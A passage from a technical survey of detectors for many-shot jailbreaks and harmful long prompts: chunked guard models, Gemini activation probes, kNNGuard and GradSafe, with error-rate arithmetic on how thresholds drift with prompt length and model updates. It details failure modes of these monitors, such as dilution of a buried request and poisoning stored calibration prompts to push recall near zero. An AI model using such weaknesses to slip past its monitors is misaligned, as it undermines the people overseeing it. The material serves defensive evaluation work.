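The piece sizes in *LongGuard* suit a single harmful passage hidden in harmless text, because the passage stands out more in a small piece. A many-shot jailbreak is harmful almost throughout, so larger pieces dilute it much less. The six guard models had a mean recall of 93.3% on unsplit many-shot prompts of about 4,000 words. If pieces of a longer attack behave like those shorter prompts, an operator could split a 32,000-word prompt into eight pieces instead of 250 and still expect to catch nearly all many-shot attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per piece, that would reduce the rate for whole prompts from 22% to 0.8%. This is a prediction, because Chen, Wu and Hu tested no pieces larger than 512 words.

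An operator could also keep the small pieces and require several alarms before flagging a prompt. With 250 pieces, independent errors and a false-alarm rate of p = 0.1% per piece, a harmless prompt has a 0.0007% chance of raising five or more alarms. If the detector catches half the pieces of a many-shot attack, it raises about 125. Neither *LongGuard* nor *LongPIBench* tested such a rule. It would miss a prompt with a single harmful passage, so a service would need another check for such prompts.

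Correlated errors limit how much this rule can help. The forum operator's 200 posts for moderation would set off far more than five alarms, because many pieces contain threats and most pieces would lack the request for labels that makes the prompt harmless.

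## How Google's probes for Gemini score a long prompt

A probe can search a long prompt for a short harmful passage without running a second model over the text. It gives every token a score based on the protected model's activations, then combines the scores into one number for the whole prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe's success on long prompts depends heavily on how it combines the scores. A probe that averaged them missed 99% of long attacks, while one that used the highest average over ten neighbouring tokens missed 3% and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

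Researchers at Google DeepMind trained the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The results informed the probes Google deployed in its public Gemini services, but the paper doesn't give those probes' error rates.

### From token scores to a prompt score

For each token j, the probe reads a list of numbers from a layer halfway through the model. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned coefficient and adds up the results to get the token's score, s_j. The other probes first pass the list through a small neural network, then compute both a score and a positive weight, a_j, which sets how much the token counts. Kramár and colleagues compared these ways of combining the scores of n tokens:

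mean = (1/n) · Σ s_j

attention-weighted mean = Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j

maximum = max over j of s_j

maximum of rolling means = max over t of [ Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j ], with both sums over the ten tokens that end at t

Google calls the version with the maximum MultiMax. Every probe except the linear ones has several heads, usually ten. Each head learns its own scores, and the probe adds up the heads' results. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the maximum of rolling means, with 40-token windows and no attention weights.

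The training set held 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short, and each had one label for the whole prompt rather than a label for each token. Training adjusted the probe until the combined score of a prompt's tokens matched the prompt's label. The token scores therefore depend on the rule used to combine them in training, and the probe may do badly if the operator switches to another rule.

### A worked example

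Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens. Each token in a harmful 100-token passage scores +5, and every other token scores −1. A second prompt of the same length is harmless, but one token, perhaps the name of a hacking tool, also scores +5. The probe has one head, weights all tokens equally and flags any prompt with a combined score above zero.

| Rule | Prompt with harmful passage | Harmless prompt with stray token |
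|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average | 5 | 2 |
| Maximum of ten-token means | 5 | −0.4 |

The mean for the harmful prompt is (100 × 5 − 99,900) / 100,000, or −0.994, so the probe misses the attack. The maximum catches it but also flags the harmless prompt. The exponential moving average weights each new token's score and the previous average equally, so the stray token still raises it to 2. In a ten-token window, nine ordinary tokens outweigh the stray one, and the mean is (5 − 9) / 10, or −0.4.

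However, two adjacent stray tokens would raise the ten-token mean to +0.2, and the probe would flag the prompt. In a 40-token window, it would take seven stray tokens. With a longer window, harmless text can contain longer technical phrases without being flagged, but the probe may also miss a short harmful request because the harmless tokens around it lower the mean.

An attention-weighted mean is subject to the same dilution as a guard model's attention. The probe can still detect the passage if the passage receives more than one-sixth of the total weight, because the combined score is then positive. This requires each harmful token to have about 200 times the weight of an ordinary one. The required ratio falls to 1.8 if the same passage is in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and rises to about 2,000 in a prompt of a million. A probe trained on short prompts can therefore classify them well without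 learning to weight harmful tokens nearly heavily enough for long ones.

### Errors on prompts of a million tokens

To build long test prompts, Kramár and colleagues took short, ordinary coding requests from user traffic, asked Gemini to recall related public code repositories, and added enough of that code to nearly fill the model's context window. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the attacks, they placed a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

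The table shows the error rates on these prompts. The last three rows are for Gemini models that received a written instruction to classify the prompt. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automated program search, designed one of the probes.

| Detector | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 13.5% | 1.7% |
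| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax, trained as an attention probe | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, trained with the maximum | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Rolling probe (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% |

The results resemble those of the worked example. The two averaging probes trained on short prompts raised few false alarms but missed most of the attacks. Taking the maximum caught the attacks but also flagged many harmless prompts. In the paper's results, the attention probe raised too few alarms on long prompts, although the text describes the problem as too many.

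A test on short prompts would not have revealed the attention probe's weakness. On those prompts, it missed 10.0% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts, while the rolling probe missed 8.6% and flagged 0.7%. An operator who saw only these results might well prefer the attention probe.

Taking the maximum instead makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because every token is another chance for one, like every piece of a split prompt. Extra heads can make this worse, since each one adds its own maximum. The false positive rate of the MultiMax probe trained with the maximum rose from 7.8% with 10 heads to 82.1% with 20.

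*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) supports the idea that averaging loses more as text gets longer, though in a different task, detecting false statements in model answers. On one model, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points of AUROC as the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. This result doesn't show how many false alarms the maximum would raise at a given threshold.

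The differences among the best detectors could be due to chance. The published rates are consistent with a test of 812 harmless prompts and 231 attacks, so the rolling probe raised ten false alarms and missed seven attacks. Its 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.6% to 2.3% for false positives and 1% to 6% for false negatives. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on separate validation prompts. When they resampled those runs, the rolling probe beat AlphaEvolve's probe about half the time, but beat the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time.

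AlphaEvolve's result is also harder to interpret than the rolling probe's. The system generated and tested about 2,500 designs, and the two that the researchers kept both used a form of the maximum. According to an appendix, the scores that designs received during the search depended partly on long prompts. The probe itself was trained only on short prompts, but the search could favour designs that happened to work on long ones.

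### What training on long prompts costs

Another option was to keep the attention probe and train it on long prompts, which cut its false negative rate from 87.9% to 1.3%. The attention rule can therefore handle a million tokens if the training data includes long prompts, but this training cost 22 times as much.

Training on long prompts took more resources mostly because of the data that had to be moved. To train a probe quickly, a developer computes the activations once, stores them, and reuses them for every pass over the training set. Google doesn't publish Gemini's dimensions, but suppose a model has 4,000 activations per token at the chosen layer and stores each in two bytes. A 1,000-token prompt then takes 8 megabytes, and a million-token prompt takes 8 gigabytes. The activations for the full set of long prompts didn't fit in the memory of Google's training chips, so the team had to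 build software that kept swapping data in and out.

The rolling probe is nearly as accurate without that expense. It also takes very few computing resources to run, because it needs to keep only the values for the last ten tokens and the highest average so far as the model reads the prompt.

The 1.3% may also understate how often the probe trained on long prompts misses attacks. Unlike the rates in all the other rows, it doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses out of 231. It does match 23 misses out of 1,718, the size of the attack test set before the researchers removed requests that also appeared in the training data. If they tested this probe on the larger set, many of the test requests were already in its training data in short form.

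An operator may not need the rolling rule when training and test prompts are alike. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on public datasets about ethics, news topics and truthfulness, using a small open model. The plain attention probe did as well as any, with a median AUROC of 0.983, and the rolling probe reached 0.979. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results with attention-weighted and plain means. They were looking for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, and they suggest that whether a conversation fits that description often depends on all of its tokens. Taking the maximum is better suited to finding a short passage in a long text.

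### How the weights set the threshold

Each probe still needed a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one with the lowest weighted error on their validation prompts:

weighted error = (50F + 5M + 2H) / 57

F is the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, M is the false negative rate, and H is the false positive rate on hard negatives, such as a request to explain how a past breach happened. The published test scores fit this formula if each rate is averaged over all test sets of its kind. H has a low weight because the researchers accept occasional false alarms on hard negatives but want almost none on ordinary prompts.

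With weights of 50 and 5, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it catches at least one more percentage point of attacks for each extra 0.1 percentage points of false alarms on ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a missed attack therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. At one in 100,000, it counts as much as about 10,000.

The weight on hard negatives probably affected only the final test score, not the choice of threshold, because the paper lists no hard negatives among the validation prompts. The main list of datasets shows no long prompts in validation either, so the researchers set the thresholds on short text and then applied them to prompts of nearly a million tokens.

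In an earlier version of the work, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the false negative rates were extremely high, and published both sets of results. The table shows the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate on long prompts.

| Probe | Missed attacks weighted 5 | Missed attacks weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling probe (selected) | 1.2% / 3.0% | 0.4% / 10.0% |
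| AlphaEvolve's probe | 1.7% / 4.8% | 0.2% / 30.3% |
| MultiMax, trained as an attention probe | 44.0% / 0.0% | 3.8% / 2.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% / 87.9% | 0.0% / 92.2% |

In the example with 100 attacks among 1,000,000 long prompts, the rolling probe would catch 97 attacks and raise about 12,300 false alarms with the higher weight. With the lower weight, it would catch 90 and raise about 3,700. Each of the seven additional attacks caught adds about 1,200 false alarms, slightly more than the limit of 1,000 implied by the weights at this base rate. Fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct with the higher weight, and 2.4% with the lower one.

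The change was much larger for the MultiMax probe, whose false positive rate fell from 44.0% to 3.8% while it missed only five of the 231 attacks. Much of the 44% therefore seems to come from a badly placed threshold rather than from taking the maximum, although the new weights may also have changed which of the 100 training runs the researchers kept. The attention probe might also catch more attacks with a lower threshold, since it flagged none of the 812 harmless prompts. An AUROC for long prompts would help distinguish a bad threshold from a bad ranking, but the paper doesn't report one.

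Whether a probe appears to beat a prompted model also depends on the weights. When missed attacks have a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error, at 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected rolling probe. With a weight of 1, the rolling probe has the second-lowest error and Flash has the eighth-lowest. Flash returns a verdict without a score, so the researchers could not adjust its threshold for the new weights. They tried eight other instructions, but none reduced both types of error. Neither set of results supports the paper's claim that one version of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models.

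A probe can also miss every long attack and still have a low weighted error. Long attacks make up one of five attack sets, so missing all of them adds only about 1.8 percentage points to the error, while flagging every long harmless prompt adds 44. As a result, the plain attention probe has a lower error (3.53%) than the MultiMax probe trained with the maximum (5.35%), even though it misses 88% of long attacks and the MultiMax probe misses 0.4%. If we apply the same weights of 50 and 5 to long prompts alone, the attention probe's error is 8.0%, the rolling probe's 1.4% and Flash's 1.2%. This separate calculation is more useful to an operator worried about many-shot jailbreaks.

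### Passing uncertain prompts to Gemini

A probe can handle most prompts by itself and leave the rest to a more expensive model. This arrangement is a cascade. Kramár and colleagues gave theirs two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| τ₁ or lower | Pass |
| Between τ₁ and τ₂ | Ask a Gemini model |
| τ₂ or higher | Flag |

The cost per prompt is roughly

cost = c_probe + d · c_model

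where d is the share of prompts that the probe passes on. The probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a prompted model, so nearly all the cost comes from the second term.

To find good thresholds, the researchers started with a cascade that sends every prompt to Gemini, then gradually let the probe decide more of them. At each step, the probe took over either the lowest-scoring remaining prompts, which it passes, or the highest-scoring ones, which it flags. The researchers chose whichever option added less weighted error per Gemini call avoided. Sometimes the error fell because the probe was right about a prompt that Gemini got wrong.

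This explains why a cascade of the rolling probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error. At every cost, pairing the probe with Flash worked better than pairing it with the more expensive Pro.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much the cascade saves. It reports that 8% of prompts are sent to Flash in one place and about 3% in another, and elsewhere puts the cascade's cost at about one-fiftieth of Flash's. The saving is between 92% and 98%, depending on which figure is right. These percentages may not hold for a service with many long prompts, because running Flash on one prompt of 900,000 tokens costs about as much as running it on 900 prompts of 1,000 tokens.

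The improvement in accuracy is also uncertain. The confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and the researchers chose the best threshold using the test prompts, so the result is somewhat better than it would be on new prompts. They consider this harmless because they varied so little.

McKenzie and colleagues built an earlier cascade that sent the prompts with probe scores closest to the median to a larger model, then averaged the two models' scores. This worked on their test sets, where half the examples were positive. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, nearly all the prompts sent to the larger model would be ordinary ones. Fixed thresholds such as τ₁ and τ₂ avoid this problem.

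An operator who wants fewer false alarms could set τ₂ so high that the probe never blocks a prompt by itself. Flash would then check every prompt the probe flags, and the service would block only those Flash also flags. On the test with 231 attacks, the probe missed seven and Flash missed 14, so requiring both to flag a prompt would catch between 91% and 94% of attacks. The number of false alarms would depend on how often both flag the same harmless prompts, which Kramár and colleagues don't report. If their errors were independent, about 91 of the probe's 12,300 false alarms per million prompts would remain, and about half of all alarms would be correct. In the worst case, the probe would also flag every harmless prompt that Flash flags, and about 7,400 false alarms would remain.

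Some overlap is likely, since both detectors rely on how a Gemini model processes the text. A probe is still well suited to a cascade. McKenzie and colleagues found that at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of the conversations it was meant to find, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. They concluded that neither was good enough to be used for acting on users directly, and that a probe is more useful where a false alarm only leads to a further check.

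### A buried request and a many-shot prompt

Kramár and colleagues name many-shot jailbreaking as one of the changes their probes should withstand, but they report no separate result for it. Each of their long attacks contains one harmful request among code repositories, whereas nearly every exchange in a many-shot jailbreak is harmful. This difference could change which rule works best. If half the tokens in the worked example scored +5 and the other half −1, the mean would be 2, so the averaging probe that missed 99% of buried requests might catch such a prompt.

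The rolling probe has an advantage if the examples gradually change how the model represents harmful text, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues saw in two small models. Gemini processes a prompt from start to finish, so the activations for the first exchange cannot depend on later exchanges. If the rolling probe flags the first exchange alone, it will also flag the prompt after 200 more are added, because its score is a maximum, which added text cannot lower. A mean could fall below the threshold if the later exchanges scored low. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on many-shot prompts.

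The same property can cause false alarms. Once a harmless passage pushes a window's score above the threshold, later text can't cancel the alarm. If a forum operator pastes in 200 threatening posts and asks for labels only at the end, the probe scores the posts before the model reaches the request. Putting the request first might help, because the activations for each post can then reflect it.

The 812 harmless long prompts in the test include nothing like this. Each is an ordinary coding request with related code, and none are chat logs or sets of labelled examples. The hard negatives are short prompts, of which the rolling probe flagged 6.7%, and multi-turn conversations, of which it flagged 11.5%. A security company's codebase could hold thousands of passages that resemble these hard negatives, and a single high-scoring window is enough for the probe to flag the whole prompt.

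In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring by attention weights or by the maximum relies too much on a few high-scoring tokens, which leads to false alarms on expert text about chemistry or biology. They trained probes on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and added a penalty for isolated peaks in harmless examples. On their biology tests, the new probe outperformed every other probe they compared, including the rolling one. At a false positive rate of 1%, they report a 35.55% gain in recall over strong earlier probes.

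Requiring several high-scoring windows gives only limited protection against false positives, because neighbouring windows overlap. In the worked example, a harmless ten-token phrase at +5 per token scores 5 under the ten-token rule and about 2.7 under the new rule, since the eight highest-scoring windows all contain most or all of the phrase. The extra penalty in training may provide part of the protection. He and colleagues tested exchanges averaging about 3,000 tokens, so their false positive rates don't show what would happen over a million tokens.

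Many-shot prompts also fall between the lengths that Kramár and colleagues tested. Their short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, and their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000. The longest attacks that Anil and colleagues tried in 2024 had nearly 70,000. An operator would need to measure how often the probes miss attacks and flag harmless prompts at that length, using matched sets of harmless examples, and repeat the measurements after any change to the model.

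These probes detect only cyberattacks, so a many-shot prompt filled with instructions for making a weapon might not raise their scores. A service would need either one probe trained on many kinds of harm or a separate probe for each kind, and the false alarms from separate probes would add up.

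## Thresholds that drift with prompt length and model updates

A carefully chosen threshold can still give the wrong false positive rate if the detector's scores shift. Scores may shift when prompts are longer than those used to set the threshold. If the detector reads the protected model's activations, they may also shift when that model is updated. In one test, a model update raised a probe's false positive rate from 1% to 15% while its AUROC hardly changed. The studies in this section show how a threshold can fail, but none tested many-shot jailbreaks, so they don't show how often it would fail on that attack.

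### How kNNGuard scores a prompt

kNNGuard is a detector that needs no training. The operator collects a small set of labelled examples, and the detector finds the ones that a new prompt most resembles inside the model. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, report F1 scores as good as or better than those of fine-tuned guardrails, at ten times the speed of a fine-tuned safety classifier. Adapting the detector to a new task only requires a new set of examples.

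Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested the method on two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, with 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples. For each example, kNNGuard stores the activations at the last token from nine layers of the model. It then finds the 13 stored examples nearest to the new prompt at each layer and computes

layer score = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ)

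where yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one, and dᵢ is the example's distance from the prompt. Nearer examples count for more. With only three neighbours, an unsafe one at distance 0.5 and safe ones at 0.8 and 1.0, the weights are 2, 1.25 and 1, and the score is 2 / 4.25, or 0.47. The prompt's overall score is an average over the layers that gives more weight to those that best separate the safe examples from the unsafe ones.

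The full version of kNNGuard adds a text comparison. A small separate model, MiniLM, turns each text into a list of numbers, and the detector finds the nearest examples in the same way. kNNGuard then uses whichever of the two scores is further from 0.5, or blends them if neither is clearly further.

### Why short examples fail on long prompts

Ronchetti measured AUROC on Aegis 2.0, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, using stored examples of at most 256 tokens. The results are averages over the two models.

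| Prompt length | Activations only | Full kNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens | 0.742 | 0.778 |
| 257 to 1,000 tokens | 0.682 | 0.773 |
| Over 1,000 tokens | 0.554 | 0.721 |

On the longest prompts, the activations did barely better than chance. Ronchetti attributes this to a mismatch in length between the prompts and the examples, MiniLM's input limit, and dilution.

The length mismatch matters because kNNGuard rescales all activations by the mean and spread of the stored examples. If long prompts produce different activations, they end up far from every short example, and the nearest ones are little evidence of whether the prompt is safe. Ronchetti measured this on another task, detecting false claims in answers about a passage. On Qwen, the similarity between the average harmless example and the average harmless prompt was 0.840 for short prompts, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255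 for long ones. Since similarity was lowest at medium length, length can't be the only cause of the drop. The short examples all came from one of the six datasets in that test, so differences in subject and style probably contributed.

Ronchetti cites Kale and Vishwanath's *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) as evidence that activations shift with length, but the paper's main finding is about length as a confounder, the problem that Ozmen and Majumdar measured in conversations. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used only seven numbers, such as position in the conversation and text length, and none of the model's activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test for prompt-injection probes. When they compared each attack with the same point in the same conversation without the injected text, its AUROC fell to between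 0.65 and 0.75. Probes trained in the standard way wrongly flagged a median of 80% of these matched harmless cases at the default threshold. Adding similar cases to the training data reduced this to 17% in applications that were included in training.

MiniLM processes only the first 256 tokens of a prompt. This mattered little on Aegis 2.0, where the harmful topic usually runs through the whole prompt, and the text comparison alone still reached 0.785 on long prompts. In a many-shot jailbreak with about 300 tokens per shot, those tokens would cover only part of the first exchange. That might be enough to recognise harmful content, but not to distinguish an attack from a harmless moderation prompt that opens with a threatening post.

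Dilution affects the activations because kNNGuard reads them only at the last token, which has to represent the entire prompt.

### Reference sets for each length

To correct the mismatch, Ronchetti built a separate set of 100 examples, each longer than 512 tokens, and used it for every prompt over 256 tokens. Each set has its own mean and spread. Choosing between them takes no extra time because the detector already has the prompt's length.

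To reduce dilution, Ronchetti read the activations at every 256th token, scored each reading and averaged the two highest scores. Each reading reflects all the text up to that point, unlike the pieces in chunked detection. For this test, Ronchetti also replaced MiniLM with a model that can read up to 32,768 tokens and had it score the text in overlapping pieces.

| Method, prompts over 1,000 tokens | Activations only | Full kNNGuard |
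|---|---|---|
| Short examples | 0.554 | 0.721 |
| Short and long examples in one set | 0.672 | 0.876 |
| Separate sets by length | 0.722 | 0.886 |
| Separate sets, windows and new text model | 0.828 | 0.853 |

Mixing short and long examples in one set helped on long prompts but lowered the full detector's AUROC on short ones from 0.778 to about 0.746. Keeping short and long examples in separate sets avoided that loss. Windows worked best for activations, but the full detector did best with separate sets and the original MiniLM.

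The text comparison alone reached 0.894 with the longer examples, slightly more than the full detector, so the activations added nothing on this test. That gain suggests the longer examples helped for reasons other than length. MiniLM reads at most 256 tokens of any text, so the longer examples probably also resembled the long prompts in subject or style.

The choice of length bands also affects detection. On the false-claims task, separate sets lowered the AUROC of the activations on medium prompts from 0.710 to 0.649, while a mixed set raised it to 0.853. Ronchetti attributes the drop to the many medium prompts that had between 257 and 512 tokens, which were too long for the short set but shorter than every example in the long one. An operator therefore needs examples from across each band.

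Even the improved detector is weak for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. If scores follow normal curves with equal spread, as in the earlier calculations, then at a false positive rate of 1%, recall is about 2% for an AUROC of 0.554, 16% for 0.828, and 27% for 0.886. These are rough estimates, because Ronchetti's single-author, unreviewed preprint reports AUROC but not false positive rates.

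With windows, the right threshold may also depend on prompt length. A 1,000-token prompt has about four readings and a 6,400-token prompt has 25. As with chunked detection, each extra reading is another chance for a false alarm, so a single threshold would probably flag more of the longest harmless prompts. Ronchetti's longest prompt had 6,459 tokens, which is only as long as a many-shot jailbreak with about 20 shots.

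### How an update changes the false positive rate but not AUROC

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks prompts, while the false positive rate also depends on where the scores lie relative to the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of attacks follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. Now suppose a model update adds or subtracts 1 from every score, and the operator keeps the old threshold.

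| Scores | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All 1 higher | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| All 1 lower | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

The prompts' ranking by score stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. But the operator either blocks nine times as many harmless prompts or misses most of the attacks.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found both kinds of shift in public models. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model without changing the probe or the threshold. They tested 16 updates to models of up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of the tests on a second dataset, for a total of 18.

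The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table gives the average ratio of the new false positive rate to the old one for five of the updates.

| Update | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 times | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 times | 41.3% to 68.1% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
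| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat models | 2.3 times | 77.3% to 83.9% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 times | 73.2% to 74.1% | 0.978 to 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the largest shift, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is higher than these two figures imply because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) If the same rates held in the earlier example with 100 attacks among 1,000,000 prompts, the probe would catch 79 attacks instead of 40, but false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to 151,000.

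An operator who already runs a chat model should expect smaller changes on average. Eight of the nine tests in Shire and Kim's first group went over the limit, but most of those updates turned a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat model. In the second group, eight updates started from a model that already had chat training. One of these more than doubled the false positive rate, and another cut it to about a twentieth. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, which may explain part of the difference.

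The average false positive rate can also hide a change for particular users. After the Phi update, the rate on ordinary prompts rose by only about 17%, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many XSTest prompts that look harmful but are safe. An operator with many users in security or medicine would want to track these prompts separately.

Updates sometimes damage the ranking as well. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes for four tasks on two small models. After quantization, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. After LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, it fell by that much in 43%. In their own LoRA tests, Shire and Kim found a median fall of about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037, and could not explain the difference. Duan's probes may have lost more because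 they read only the last token, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many.

### Checking and resetting the threshold

To detect a shift, Shire and Kim keep the harmless prompts that set the original threshold and score them again with the updated model. If μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the old scores, μ₁ and σ₁ those of the new ones, and T the threshold, then

estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

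where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The check raises a warning if the false positive rate appears to have at least doubled or halved. In the example above, adding 1 to every score gives a ratio of 9.2. A wider spread also matters, since raising σ from 1 to 1.2 without moving the mean gives a ratio of 2.6.

Shire and Kim tried the check on 156 combinations of update and model layer from the first group. It raised a warning for 91.8% of the combinations in which the rate had doubled or halved, and gave no warning for 89.8% of the others. A rule based on falls in AUROC caught only 1.9% of the doublings and halvings.

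Counting how many stored prompts score above the old threshold worked about as well, with figures of 93.6% and 88.6%. The number of prompts limits both methods. Of 1,000 harmless prompts, about ten should exceed a 1% threshold, but the number can range from about four to 17 by chance.

If the false positive rate has moved, the operator can choose a new threshold from the updated scores of the same stored prompts. In the nine tests of the first group, this brought the average rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. It also removed the apparent gain in detection. For the Mistral update with the largest shift, recall dropped from 79.1% to 35.1%, slightly below the 39.6% before the update.

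Resetting the threshold is safe only if the stored prompts are harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, recall after the reset fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%. A threshold that flags 1% of the stored prompts sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten harmful prompts are enough to push it above the scores of all the harmless ones. Operators should review the stored prompts and control who can change them.

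A check on harmless prompts alone also can't detect the loss of ranking that Duan found, because it doesn't measure how attacks score. After an update, the operator needs to rescore some labelled attacks too. If AUROC has fallen, the probe itself needs repair. Duan reports success with a method that maps the new activations back onto the old ones and needs no new labels. Shire and Kim found that such mappings often left the false positive rate off target, so the operator would still have to check the threshold afterwards.

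Both studies are preprints, and Duan's has a single author. Neither tested prompts as long as a many-shot jailbreak. The problem they describe mainly affects detectors that use the protected model's activations. A separate guard model takes only text as input, so its scores stay the same until the operator updates the guard model itself.

### A threshold set on artificial conversations

A detector's scores can also shift because real users write differently from the people or programs that produced the test data. GradSafe, which flagged almost no harmless prompts in *HE-Guardrail*, is an extreme example. It pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the probability of that reply. It then compares the result, called a gradient, with an average gradient from known unsafe prompts.

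In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Masoudi and two colleagues (2026) applied GradSafe to conversations on Llama 3.1 8B. They scored every run of three consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. The attacks were 537 human-written, multi-turn jailbreaks.

| Harmless conversations | AUROC | False positive rate, same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 183 artificial | 0.984 | 8.7% |
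| 2,000 real, from WildChat | 0.761 | 90.9% |

Several differences contribute to the gap. The artificial conversations were polished, covered topics such as cooking and travel, and mostly had only two user messages. The real ones matched the attacks in length, and some contained jailbreak templates, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. The researchers also chose the threshold with the best F1 on a set where about three-quarters of the conversations were attacks, which favours a low threshold.

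The detector worked better on the real conversations when it scored single messages (AUROC 0.810) than when it scored all the user's messages joined into one text (0.738). Even with single messages, it caught only 51% of attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. It did no better than chance on successful Crescendo attacks, and on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no version exceeded an AUROC of 0.591.

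This is the only one of the three main studies here that appeared at a peer-reviewed venue, an ACM workshop. Its conversations had separate user messages, whereas a many-shot jailbreak puts all its invented exchanges into a single message. The detector would therefore score the whole attack at once, even if it examined only one message at a time.

### Calibrating each length band

Sheta and Masoudi recommend thresholds that take length into account, though they didn't test any. A simple version divides prompts into length bands and sets a threshold for each:

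T_b = the lowest score t such that at most a share p of harmless prompts in band b score t or higher

*LongGuard*'s routing table also varies its settings by length, but it selects them for F1 and doesn't hold the false positive rate fixed.

An overall false positive rate can conceal a much higher rate in one length band. Suppose a service receives 900,000 short harmless prompts and 100,000 long ones, and its threshold flags 0.1% of the short prompts and 5% of the long ones. That makes 900 false alarms on short prompts and 5,000 on long ones. The overall false positive rate is 0.59%, but a long prompt is 50 times as likely as a short one to be flagged.

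The operator can lower the 5% by raising the threshold for long prompts, but the detector will then miss more long attacks, including the many-shot jailbreaks that the guardrail is meant to stop. Separate thresholds make the error rates in each band predictable, but they don't make the detector better at ranking prompts.

The prompts in each band should also come from the service's own users. Kale and Vishwanath tested a simple text classifier on AI agents in applications absent from its training data, with thresholds set to flag 1% of normal text. It caught 87% of the successful attacks when they set the threshold on the new application's traffic, but only 38% when they set it on traffic from the training applications. Their own probe was less sensitive to this choice, catching 74% with the new application's threshold and 82% with the training applications' threshold.

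For many-shot jailbreaks, each long band also needs harmless prompts with many exchanges, and scoring enough of them takes a lot of compute. Showing a false-positive rate below 0.01% requires 30,000 harmless prompts with none flagged, which at 70,000 tokens each comes to 2.1 billion tokens for one band. A detector that uses the protected model's activations has to process them again after every update to that model. An operator without enough compute for this could send flagged long prompts to a second check instead of blocking them.

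## Trained classifiers on live traffic and refused harmless requests

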